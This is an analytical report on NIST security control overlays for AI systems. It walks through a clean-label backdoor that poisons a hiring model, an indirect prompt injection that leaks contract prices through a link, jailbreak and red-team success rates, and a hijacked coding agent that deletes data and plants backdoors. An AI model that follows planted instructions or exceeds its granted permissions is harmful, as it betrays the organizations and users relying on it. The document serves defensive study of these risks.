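A shared account for scoring and retraining is less clear-cut. The draft only has organizations "consider" separate identities, so sharing an account doesn't breach the discussion. The assessor could still object under the control text of AC-6, because the scoring service has access it doesn't need. In such cases the discussion helps the assessor notice and explain a problem, but the finding has to be based on the control text.

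The six controls outside the moderate baseline may therefore matter more than the new discussions. An organization that adopts SC-7(10) must follow its full control text, including regular tests for exfiltration, and an assessor can ask for the results. But NIST lets organizations use as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as apply to them, so a company could decline the control.

Organizations can also make the advice enforceable themselves. If the hiring company writes into its security plan that scoring and retraining use separate accounts, an assessor can check that they do.

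### Forty-eight more candidates

NIST gives only the names of the 48 controls and enhancements that it might add. They fall roughly into nine kinds:

| Kind | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 8 | PT-4, Consent; SI-19(6), Differential Privacy |
| Developers' work | 8 | SA-11(5), Penetration Testing; SA-15(6), Continuous Improvement |
| Separation, storage and connections | 8 | SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest; SC-39, Process Isolation |
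| Code, inputs and outputs | 7 | SI-10, Information Input Validation; SI-15, Information Output Filtering |
| Access and changes | 6 | CM-3, Configuration Change Control; CM-4(1), Separate Test Environments |
| Logging, monitoring and testing | 6 | AU-6, Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting; CA-7, Continuous Monitoring |
| Supply chain | 2 | SR-4, Provenance; SR-11, Component Authenticity |
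| Physical equipment | 2 | PE-9(2), Automatic Voltage Controls; PE-14(2), Monitoring with Alarms and Notifications |
| Failure | 1 | SI-17, Fail-Safe Procedures |

Some controls fit only one of the use cases. SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The maintenance system can accept data only from registered sensors, but a company that accepted résumés only from registered sources could not take applications from the public. Most of the privacy controls matter far more for the system that handles résumés than for the maintenance system. The two physical controls may be on the list because the servers that train models use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat.

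*Differential privacy* needs some explanation. In an ordinary system, SI-19(6) means adding random noise to published statistics so that nobody can work out one person's data from them. Developers can add noise during training for the same purpose. Let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ in one person's record, *A* the training method and *S* any set of possible models. Training is differentially private, with privacy parameter ε, if

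Pr[*A*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D′*) is in *S*].

With ε = 0.1, one applicant's record can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely. This limits membership inference, because training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without that person's record. It also limits what one poisoned record can do, and Hamin and colleagues list it as a defence against targeted poisoning, though it often reduces accuracy. The protection weakens against a group. If 20 applicants work together, the factor becomes e^(20 × 0.1), or about 7.4.

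Under *SI-17*, an organization decides in advance what the system does when a given failure occurs. The maintenance system could return to a fixed inspection schedule, and the hiring company could have people read the applications. Defining failure is the difficult part, because a model that has started to make poor predictions still runs normally.

### A worthless certificate

Suppose a dishonest recruitment agency wants to get weak candidates past the hiring model. It invents a "Norwell Certificate in Operations" and adds it to the résumés of 20 strong candidates. The company interviews 400 people that quarter, including all 20, and hires 100, including 16 of the 20. It then updates the model with the results. Because 80% of interviewees with the certificate got a job, compared with 22% of the others, the model learns to give candidates with the certificate higher scores. The agency can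 then sell the certificate to weak candidates who want to raise their scores.

In the taxonomy this is a clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021). In a backdoor attack, the attacker must control some of the training data and, later, the inputs to the finished model. Here the agency gets both the training data and the inputs through the public application form.

None of the controls stops the first 20 résumés. They contain no commands for SI-3(8) to detect, they are in the right format for SI-10, and they are too few to look like a flood of traffic under SC-5(3). AC-6 doesn't stop them either, because the agency needs no access beyond the form.

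Nothing in the interviews looks suspicious, because the candidates really are good and the interviewers record honest results. If a corrupt recruiter had changed the records instead, AC-6 might have denied the recruiter access, and monitoring under SI-4(2) might have shown who made the edits.

The update is the company's best chance to catch the attack, but most of the checks then would miss it. A scan under RA-5 would find no flaw in the software. Data filters look for examples that differ from the rest or harm the model, and Hamin and colleagues describe one that discards any example lowering accuracy. These 20 examples probably raise accuracy on the company's recent data, so that filter would keep them and the new model would meet its quality metrics under SA-15(1).

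CM-4 could catch it if the company examines changes in the model's behaviour, not just its accuracy. Analysts could score the same old résumés with both versions in a separate test environment, as in CM-4(1), and examine the largest differences. They could also add the certificate to a mediocre résumé and see whether the score jumps. Neither the control nor NIST's discussion prescribes such tests, so a company could satisfy CM-4 and still release the model.

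Even a jump in the score wouldn't prove an attack, since a genuine certificate might have the same effect. Hamin and colleagues cite research showing that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data unless the defender assumes more about the attack. To confirm an attack, someone would have to look up the certificate and find that no such qualification exists.

If the company misses it, weak candidates start to get interviews and fail them. Under SI-4(2), the company could set an alert for a growing gap between scores and interview results. The next update would also partly undo the damage, because the model would learn from these failures. But the company would never find out how well the applicants rejected by the model would have done, because it didn't interview them.

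For the clean-up, the organization can return to the old model using the earlier configurations it keeps under CM-2(3), while people screen applications under SI-17. Provenance records under SR-4 would help it find the 20 résumés and retrain without them.

A cruder attack would be easier to handle. Thousands of nonsense résumés would mostly fail the screening, so they would never produce interview results to train on. If they did get into the training data, they would make the model worse for everyone, and Hamin and colleagues say ordinary performance metrics usually reveal that kind of poisoning. They call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against.

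### Accuracy, drift and bias

Hamin and colleagues exclude inaccuracy from their taxonomy when no attacker causes it. NIST is less strict in the overlay, where its discussion of CM-4 mentions bias, drift and accuracy. Drift is a mismatch that develops gradually between a model and the world. If a company trained its hiring model on warehouse staff and now mostly hires engineers, the model will make poor predictions even though nobody has attacked it.

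Such problems may not belong in a security document. Security staff may know little about whether a selection process is fair, and others in the organization are usually responsible for that. Including every problem with model quality would also make the overlay longer and harder to use. The taxonomy has no code for drift, which may be why the CM-4 entry cites evasion instead.

But SP 800-53 has always covered more than attacks. NIST's summary of the catalogue also lists human errors and natural disasters. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* says the overlays are supposed to protect integrity as well as confidentiality and availability, and someone who relies on a wrong prediction suffers the same harm whatever caused it.

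Staff also need to measure accuracy because they won't notice a fall unless they know what is normal. Even when they notice one, they can't immediately tell whether drift or poisoning caused it. Some defences reduce accuracy too. For example, training a model on adversarial samples, as in task PW.3.3 of SP 800-218A, usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Retraining a model to correct for drift can even give an attacker a chance to poison it. Hamin and colleagues describe systems that detect attacks on industrial equipment, which operators often retrain because the equipment's normal readings change over time. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors so that the system learns to accept them and misses a later attack. NIST's maintenance model also learns from operating data. This risk is more important because NIST argues for continuously monitoring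 and updating AI systems, and every update that uses new data is another opportunity for poisoning.

There is a weaker case for including bias. If a model has always scored women lower than equally qualified men, CM-4 may never reveal it, because the control applies to changes. But if the gap suddenly widens after an update, that is a change, and it could result from drift, a mistake or an attack. Researchers have shown that poisoning can target a subgroup of people. The overlay should therefore recommend comparing results between groups before and after each update. The people responsible for fair hiring should decide how large a gap is acceptable.

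## Generative AI and prompt injection

A résumé can mislead the hiring model, but only a language model, such as one that summarizes the résumé, may follow instructions written in it. NIST plans to cover such models in IR 8605B, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems: Adapting and Using Generative AI*. The overlay has no public draft yet, but its use case is the internal staff assistant that Pillitteri and Vassilev described in their webinar.

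### Six versions of one assistant

Pillitteri and Vassilev describe six versions of the assistant, combining two places to run the model with three kinds of source material to retrieve. They don't rate the versions, but the risks clearly differ.

| Sources | Model on the organization's own servers | Model on a supplier's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Internal files | An attacker has to get text into the files, perhaps in an invoice that staff save | The same, and the supplier receives passages from the files |
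| Internal files and the web | Anyone with a web page can try to plant instructions, and confidential passages may be in the same prompt | The same, and the supplier receives the confidential passages |
| The web | Anyone can try to plant instructions, but there is less to steal | The same, and the supplier sees what staff ask about |

Mixing internal and external sources is the most dangerous choice because an outsider's text and the company's secrets can end up in the same prompt. Using only internal files isn't entirely safe either, since they include emails and reports that outsiders wrote.

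Where a model is hosted mostly affects confidentiality and control. It has less effect on whether a prompt injection works, because the model has the same weakness on anyone's servers. A company that uses a supplier depends on the contract for logs and notice of updates. A company that runs its own model can log everything but has to install new safeguards itself, which a supplier might do faster.

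Pillitteri and Vassilev's slides list prompt injection and indirect prompt injection as separate risks. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material that the model will read, rather than typing it into the assistant. This matters more for an internal assistant because people without an account can carry out the attack. The slides match controls only to model poisoning, so NIST has not yet published a set of controls for prompt injection.

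### Why SQL injection has a cure

SI-10, Information Input Validation, depends on a definition of valid input, such as a permitted length, range or set of characters. Nobody can write one for the questions users ask an assistant or the web pages it might retrieve, because any text could be valid.

Databases used to have a similar problem. SQL injection works when a website's program pastes whatever a customer types, such as an order number, straight into a database command.

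Developers can prevent SQL injection with a *parameterized query*. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the customer's text separately. The database has already parsed the command, so it treats the text only as a value to look up. If the text contains a command, the database searches for an order with that text as its number and finds nothing. SP 800-53 recommends this kind of separation in SI-10(6), Injection Prevention.

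Language models don't separate instructions from data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. Developers can make attacks harder by putting retrieved text inside tags, training the model to prioritize the developer's instructions, or running a detector over the input. But a model trained to treat tagged text as data will sometimes follow instructions in it anyway. Lists of forbidden phrases are even less effective because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

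NIST's draft advice for predictive AI under SI-3(8) is to check inputs for system commands. This would help even less against prompt injection, because the malicious instruction might be a polite request to recommend a particular supplier, which a search for commands wouldn't find. NIST should leave that advice out of IR 8605B.

SI-10 can still help protect a language model. Software can limit the length of retrieved passages, reject unexpected file types and remove text that a human reader couldn't see. Under SI-10(5), an organization could also restrict retrieval to approved websites. This would exclude most attackers but also most of the web, and attackers might still be able to post comments on an approved site.

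### Planning for a model that obeys

David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Developers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C advises them to assume that it will remain in a language model and to limit what an attacker could gain from it, preferably with ordinary code that doesn't rely on the model.

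*SI-15, Information Output Filtering*, is the control for checking that a program's output matches what the organization expects. A filter can easily detect a page that shows 10,000 orders instead of one. It is much harder to specify what a summary should contain, so a filter may miss one that leaves out an important warning. Filters work better for narrow checks, such as encoding scripts so that they don't run, removing links to unapproved addresses and blocking anything in the format of a password or account number. An attacker may get around the last check by having the model spell the number out in words.

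*SC-32, System Partitioning*, allows a stronger defence. One part of the system can read web pages without access to internal files, while another has access to the files but not the pages. The first part might pass the second only a price and a delivery time, both as numbers. Even if the numbers are false, they can't carry an instruction, and SI-10 can be used to check them because valid input can now be defined. If the first part passes on a written summary instead, the summary can contain a malicious instruction, and the partition gives much less protection.

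*AC-6, Least Privilege*, limits what the assistant can retrieve. At a minimum, it should search with the rights of the employee who asked the question, so that an injection can't make it retrieve files the employee couldn't open. David C describes a stricter rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant that has read a public web page could then no longer search the company's files. This is safe but inconvenient, and it would largely rule out the mixed-source version in NIST's use case.

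SI-15, like SC-32, is in none of the three security baselines, so an organization that meets NIST's starting assumption could have no output filter and no partition. The generative overlay should add both controls.

### A theorem about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof about guardrails, the rules and filters that are supposed to stop an AI system from doing what its owner forbids. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Vassilev (2026) published it in *IEEE Security & Privacy* as *Robust AI Security and Alignment*.

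In the preprint, Vassilev (2025) starts with an ideal system with unlimited computing power that accepts prompts of any length. The system contains information that its owner wants to protect, and a policy forbids some prompts. Infinitely many prompts are forbidden, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. The guardrails are a *checker*, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify.

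The argument follows a 1974 version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It concerns this statement about a forbidden prompt *x*:

*T*: every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits.

1. Only a finite number of programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so *T* is true for infinitely many of them.
2. Now write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, from short to long. It prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of *T*.
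3. This search program is short. It has to contain the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, and some code of fixed length. If *n* is a million and the fixed code takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
4. If the program ever printed a prompt, a program of 10,020 bits would have output something that, according to the proof, needs more than a million. That is a contradiction, so the program never prints anything.

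The checker therefore never accepts a proof of *T* for any forbidden prompt, even though *T* is true for infinitely many of them.

Real systems limit the length of prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite and someone could in principle test them all. Vassilev adds a second theorem for this case and points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth for such a test. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts.

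The mathematics supports the conclusion about security less strongly than NIST's announcement suggests. *T* is about the length of programs, not harm, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that prints it. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the preprint doesn't establish the link between unprovable statements and successful attacks that this conclusion requires. The broadest version of the claim also has simple counterexamples, since no adversarial prompt can get past a filter that rejects every prompt, or one that accepts only twenty harmless questions from a fixed list.

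Such filters would make an assistant useless, so the systems that matter are those that accept ordinary language. Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing for these systems. A request to explain how people break banks' encryption might come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the system may not be able to tell which from the words alone. Vassilev is mainly concerned with users seeking forbidden answers, but notes that retrieved documents can create the same ambiguity.

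Under the policy NIST draws from the proof, red teams constantly look for new adversarial prompts, developers keep updating the guardrails against the prompts found, and organizations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev reasons that the theorem gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, so defenders can still make the search require too many resources to be worthwhile.

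This is sensible advice, but the theorem can't show how often attacks succeed, how long an attacker needs or how much an update helps. It would hold equally for a system that fails on half of all attempts and one that fails once in a billion, so organizations need measurements to tell them apart.

### What the tests measured

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes early tests by CAISI, NIST's AI centre, on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public framework in which an agent works on a simulated task, such as handling email, and comes across data containing a malicious instruction. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for this model using some of the tasks, and tried them on the others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

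Although the model is old, the gap between the two figures still shows that a company testing only with known attacks would have badly underestimated its risk. CAISI also tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% across all 25. Success rates varied widely between tasks. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious script, which is far more serious than sending a harmless email.

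Two public competitions produced much lower success rates per attempt. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in a month, of which more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. Yet the attacks in the benchmark they built from the competition data succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Attackers can reuse the attempts that work, even though most attempts in a competition fail.

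*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder task. Participants controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a web page, and had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing that action in its final answer. In most scenarios, software checked the action and a language model judged the answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

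Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers usually know less, but the rates also include clumsy attempts by beginners, so a skilled attacker could do better than the average. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. An organization that switches to a cheaper model may therefore become vulnerable to existing attacks.

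Developers also test their models with and without extra safeguards, such as filters around the model. The table gives results for three of Anthropic's models. The results for the first come from Anthropic, and those for the other two come from VentureBeat's reports on the company's tests.

| Model and setting | Success without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, web browser | 8.0% | 1.4% |
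| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, one attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% |

A single prompt injection attempt on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If every attempt had that chance independently, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. In testing, at least one succeeded only 78.6% of the time, so some attacks must have kept failing however often the testers repeated them. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts on the same model failed. A single rate for the model is therefore of little use to a buyer, and testers should use the buyer's own setting.

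Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that model as the company's most robust yet on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

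Zero successes in 129 scenarios is excellent, but if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Attackers also don't choose at random. Dziemian and colleagues point to earlier defences whose reported attack success rate was zero until researchers designed attacks specifically to defeat them.

These results support NIST's monitor-and-update policy better than the theorem does, because they show that defences improve and old tests go out of date. IR 8605B could make the policy something an assessor can check. CA-8, Penetration Testing, leaves the frequency of testing blank, and NIST could recommend testing after every change of model, with new attacks and repeated attempts.

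### A pump supplier's web page

Suppose a purchasing officer at a water company asks the internal assistant to compare three pump suppliers. The assistant retrieves the company's current contracts and the suppliers' web pages. One page contains an instruction to rank that supplier first, find the prices in its rivals' contracts and include them in a link to the supplier's website. The model follows the instruction, and the officer sees a reasonable comparison with a link for further information. Clicking the link would send the prices to the supplier.

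The supplier's instruction is in an ordinary paragraph, so cleaning the page under SI-10 doesn't remove it. If the supplier had hidden it in invisible text, cleaning might have removed it before it reached the model.

Under AC-6, the assistant can search only what the officer is allowed to open. This protects salaries and legal files, but not the rivals' prices, because she needs access to those for her work.

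A partition under SC-32 would protect the prices. The web reader would have no contracts to search and could pass on only each pump's price, delivery time and warranty period. The officer would probably still get a useful comparison, because those are mostly the facts she wanted from the web.

Without a partition, the company has to stop the prices from leaving. An output filter under SI-15 can remove the link because the address isn't on an approved list. SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration, is a backup, but the company has to apply it to staff computers as well as the assistant's server, since the connection starts on the officer's computer when the officer clicks the link.

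The filter should also record the link it removed and raise an alert under SI-4, System Monitoring. Security staff can use the logs to find the page, block it and add the attack to their tests. David C recommends watching especially for failed actions, because attackers usually need several tries to succeed. If a supplier hosts the assistant, the water company needs a contract that gives it access to the logs.

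None of these controls corrects the ranking, because it is a plausible opinion in the expected format. Even with the partition, the supplier can publish a false price or delivery time, so the officer has to check the figures against binding quotes before she buys anything. If she is too busy to do that, the company shouldn't use the assistant to choose suppliers.

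## AI agents: identity, permissions and accountability

The water company's assistant could only recommend a pump supplier. An AI agent with a purchasing account could place the order itself, and if it ordered the wrong pumps, the company would have to work out who was responsible.

NIST wrote SP 800-53 with two kinds of actor in mind, users and services. The catalogue defines a user as a person, or a process acting on a person's behalf, with authorized access to a system. A service might be a program that backs up files every night. When something goes wrong, the organization can question the person or look for the fault in the service's code. An AI agent acts for a person but chooses its own steps, so the person may not know what it did, and nobody can find the decision in its code. The agent may also start other agents, whose actions the person knows even less about.

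### What NIST has under way

IR 8605D, the planned overlay for agents, has no public draft yet. NIST describes its two use cases, single agents and groups of agents, almost identically, except that agents in a group also coordinate their actions. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that NIST assumes organizations using the overlays already have safeguards such as access control. Agents, however, make access control harder.

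CAISI asked the public about agent security in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on 8 January with comments due by 9 March. The request covered agents that make lasting changes outside their own system. The questions included how to handle approvals for consequential actions, how to undo unwanted ones, and where existing security practices might not suit agents. In May, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats that hold back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organizations share information and promote standards.

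A third project belongs to the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. On 5 February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed demonstrating how existing identity standards could work for agents inside an organization. They suggested that the demonstration could cover agents for office work, security analysis or software development. They left out assistants that only retrieve documents and answer questions, and also outside agents from untrusted sources, so the first version would not help an online shop decide whether to trust a customer's shopping agent.

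The concept paper had received more than 600 formal responses when comments closed on 2 April, according to the listing for a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, responded to CAISI's separate request and described a gap between what people expect of agents and what identity systems can currently do.

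NIST has followed up with guidance rather than a working demonstration:

- In August it published a blog post on bad habits in agent deployments, NIST's *Back to the Future*, based partly on the comments.
- In September NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that programs use to reach other services. They cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, as Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, explains.
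- In October it published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

The NCCoE has also released a summary of the comments, and its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites feedback on a rolling basis. In November Galluzzo still described the demonstration as planned. Federal agencies could use it soon. In August the intelligence official Doug Cossa said federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

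### Telling an agent from its owner

Control IA-2 in the Identification and Authentication (IA) family requires an organization to identify each of its users uniquely and link that identity to the processes acting for them. Running an agent on a developer's laptop under her login arguably meets this requirement, but the systems the agent connects to can't distinguish its commands from hers.

NIST reports that this arrangement is common, and that users also commonly share their own passwords with agents. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) also treats agents as identities in their own right.

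The closest control is IA-9, Service Identification and Authentication, which requires chosen services and applications to identify themselves before they communicate with others. IA-9 is in none of the three security baselines, so an organization that meets NIST's starting assumption for the overlays may have no control that requires its agents to identify themselves separately.

The technology for identifying agents mostly exists. The NCCoE is considering SPIFFE, a framework that gives a running program a cryptographic identity, and SCIM, a standard for creating and removing identities across many systems. But there is no agreement on what an agent's identity should describe. SPIFFE can show that a particular program is running on an approved server, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its model, instructions and tools. If a company switches an agent to another model, it is unclear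 whether it should count as the same agent.

In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask which details belong in an agent's identity and whether they should be fixed or change with each task. *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), from the identity software company Spruce Systems (SpruceID), calls for a unique identifier for every agent and an identity tied to the agent's capabilities. Two identifiers would probably work better than one. A lasting identifier would let a company switch the agent off everywhere, and a temporary one for each run would show which task an action belonged to.

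### Lending authority

Booth and colleagues ask how organizations can apply least privilege (AC-6) to agents, since an agent's owner can't predict every permission it will need.

OAuth 2.0, the main standard that the NCCoE is considering for this problem, lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. The person signs in to an *authorization server* and approves the access. The server then gives the program a token, which the program presents to the service. The token can specify which service it is for, what the program may do there and when the permission ends. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, uses OAuth for authorization.

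Basic OAuth permissions can be as broad as "change repositories", so NIST points to several additions:

- *Rich Authorization Requests* allow finer permissions, such as changing one branch of one repository.
- *Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (DPoP) has the program prove with each request that it holds a private key, so someone who steals only the token can't use it.
- *Transaction Tokens*, which are still in development, carry the details of an authorization through a chain of programs, to help ensure that permissions shrink as one program delegates to the next.

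DPoP doesn't help when an attacker hijacks the agent itself, usually through prompt injection. The agent still has its token and can use its key, so its requests look genuine. The only remaining protection is a limit on what the token permits.

Authorization is even harder when agents delegate to other agents. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* lists repeated delegation among the cases that need robust authorization. An existing OAuth extension, Token Exchange, can record that agent B is acting for agent A, which is acting for a developer. But under the standard, a service considers only the developer and agent B when deciding whether to allow a request, and agent A's role is recorded only for information. The authorization server therefore has to make sure that B receives no more access than A had.

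SP 800-53 doesn't quite require this. Under AC-6(8), an organization can prevent software from running with more privileges than the person who runs it. If the developer can delete a database but agent A can't, agent B could receive permission to delete it without breaching AC-6(8).

An agent can also disclose restricted information by combining data that the user is allowed to see. Suppose a manager may see a project's staff list and its total salary bill, but not anyone's salary. If the project has only one employee, an agent that reads both can report that employee's salary. Each request is legitimate, so a system that checks them separately would allow the disclosure. Booth and colleagues ask how to determine whether a user may see such combined results, and none of the standards they list is enough on its own to settle this.

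### Whose name goes in the log

Under AU-3, Content of Audit Records, a log entry has to show what happened, when, where, from what source and with what result, and identify the people or other entities involved. "Purchasing-bot approved order 771" can pass as a complete entry even if the bot works for 50 people and the entry doesn't identify which of them it acted for. AU-10, Non-repudiation, is stricter and calls for irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for that person, took certain actions. Only the high baseline includes AU-10.

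*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reuses an existing service account. The agent breaks spending rules and changes suppliers' bank details. Investigators have chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs, but no single record that explains what happened.

OAuth tokens can help because they can name both the agent and the person it represents. The service receiving the token still has to copy both names into its log, and a company that uses several services needs a way to match their entries, such as a run identifier that appears in every log. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, discussed the traceability of delegation at its November meeting in San Francisco (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). The session was exploratory, so a standard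 probably won't be finished soon.

Booth and colleagues also ask how agents could keep tamper-proof records of their intent. Actions are easier to record, because the service that carries out an action can log it and store the log where the agent can't change it. But an agent's account of its intent is more text from the same model, and a hijacked agent may give an innocent explanation. Recording the user's instruction and the material the agent read before acting would be more useful. The concept paper includes tracking the origin of prompts and data among its areas of interest.

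Even a perfect log showing that a developer authorized an agent to fix a bug can't prove that she wanted it to delete a database along the way. The log also becomes a detailed record of her working day. The AU controls don't settle Flanagan's question of what identifying agents means for the people they act for.

### Asking before acting

Some actions are serious enough that a person should approve them first. SP 800-53's enhancement AC-3(2), Dual Authorization, requires two people to approve commands that the organization chooses, but no baseline includes it. CM-3, which is in the moderate baseline, requires review and approval of changes to a system's configuration, but not of every purchase or email.

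It is hard to decide when an agent should ask for permission. NIST warns of *consent fatigue* and compares it to attacks in which criminals send login prompts until the victim approves one. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a week and only one request is dangerous, the developer may get into the habit of clicking "allow" because the other 199 are safe.

A sensible rule is to require approval for actions that can't easily be reversed. An agent could delete a test server without asking, since someone can easily create another, but would need approval to delete backups or send money. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a series of actions in advance. These reduce interruptions, but a hijacked agent may depart from the plan, so ordinary software has to block anything the user didn't approve.

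An approval also depends on what the approver sees. An agent that writes its own request can describe deleting backups as "clearing old files", so the approval screen should show the actual command and what it will affect. SpruceID suggests requests that a reviewer can understand without the rest of the conversation. SpruceID would also let another authorized agent approve them, which is riskier because the text that misled the first agent might mislead the second.

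OAuth can record that someone granted a permission, but not whether the person understood it. MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. The request could include a password, which would let the agent impersonate the user. NIST notes that the MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

### A coding agent fixes a date

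Suppose a company sells booking software to hotels. It has 30 code repositories and a cloud account with separate areas for testing and for the live service. Priya, a developer, asks a coding agent to fix the date format on invoices. Customers can comment on the bug report, and an attacker has posted a comment containing malicious instructions, which the agent follows.

The company could have set up the agent's access in either of these ways:

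| | Shared service account | Task-limited credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "build-bot", which the build system and several scripts also use | An identifier for this run, linked to Priya |
| Code | Read and change all 30 repositories | Read one repository and write to a new branch of it |
| Cloud | Administrator of the test and live areas | Create and delete up to five servers in the test area |
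| Credential | A key with no expiry date, stored in a configuration file | Tokens that expire after an hour |
| Name in the logs | build-bot | The run, Priya and the number of the bug report |

In the task-limited version, the company starts the agent in a container, a closed-off environment for running a program, and uses SPIFFE to give it an identity. The agent presents that identity and proof of Priya's request to the authorization server, which issues one token for the repository and another for the test area. Each service checks that the token it receives is meant for that service, is still valid and covers the requested action.

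The hijacked agent now tries to do what the attacker wants:

| Attacker's aim | With the shared account | With task-limited credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Steal source code | Can copy all 30 repositories | Can copy one |
| Delete hotels' bookings | Can delete them from the live service | Can't reach them |
| Plant a backdoor | Can change the live code directly | Can put it in the new branch, where a reviewer may miss it |
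| Mine cryptocurrency | Can start servers up to the limits of the whole account | Can start five, which keep running until someone deletes them |
| Return next month | Can send the attacker the key, which works until someone replaces it | Needs a new token |

The shared account also slows the clean-up. Security staff have to separate the agent's actions from those of the build system and the scripts, and replacing the key interrupts all of them. With task-limited credentials, staff can search for a single run and block that agent.

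The restrictions have a weak point in the build system. When the agent saves its branch, the build system may test the new code automatically, using build-bot's key. The agent can write the tests, so it could include one that uses the key to delete the bookings. The company has to keep live credentials away from code that nobody has reviewed. An assessor who looked only at the agent's own tokens would miss this problem.

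Task-limited access is also more work to manage. If Priya's bug turns out to be in a date library in another repository, the agent needs a new token, which somebody has to approve. If this happens several times a day, developers will be tempted to go back to build-bot. NIST similarly says that consumers will keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure alternative is also easy.

### Do agents need controls of their own?

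The argument for using existing controls is that most of these failures are old. NIST argues that shared credentials, permanent keys and excessive access have troubled identity systems for decades, and that solutions for agents will build on established practice. Flanagan likewise found that much of the IETF discussion wasn't particularly new, although agents increase the speed and scale of the problems. The booking company example supports this view. The company shouldn't have given even an ordinary script a permanent key with full access, and it can make every change in the permissions table with controls already in the catalogue.

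The firm Aegis Labs (2026) disagrees, arguing in its submission to the NCCoE that agents are a third class of actor, alongside people and service accounts, and need their own authorization model. It proposes a model it developed itself. A new category wouldn't by itself have prevented anything in the example, since the company could have given the agent a separate identity and narrow permissions without one.

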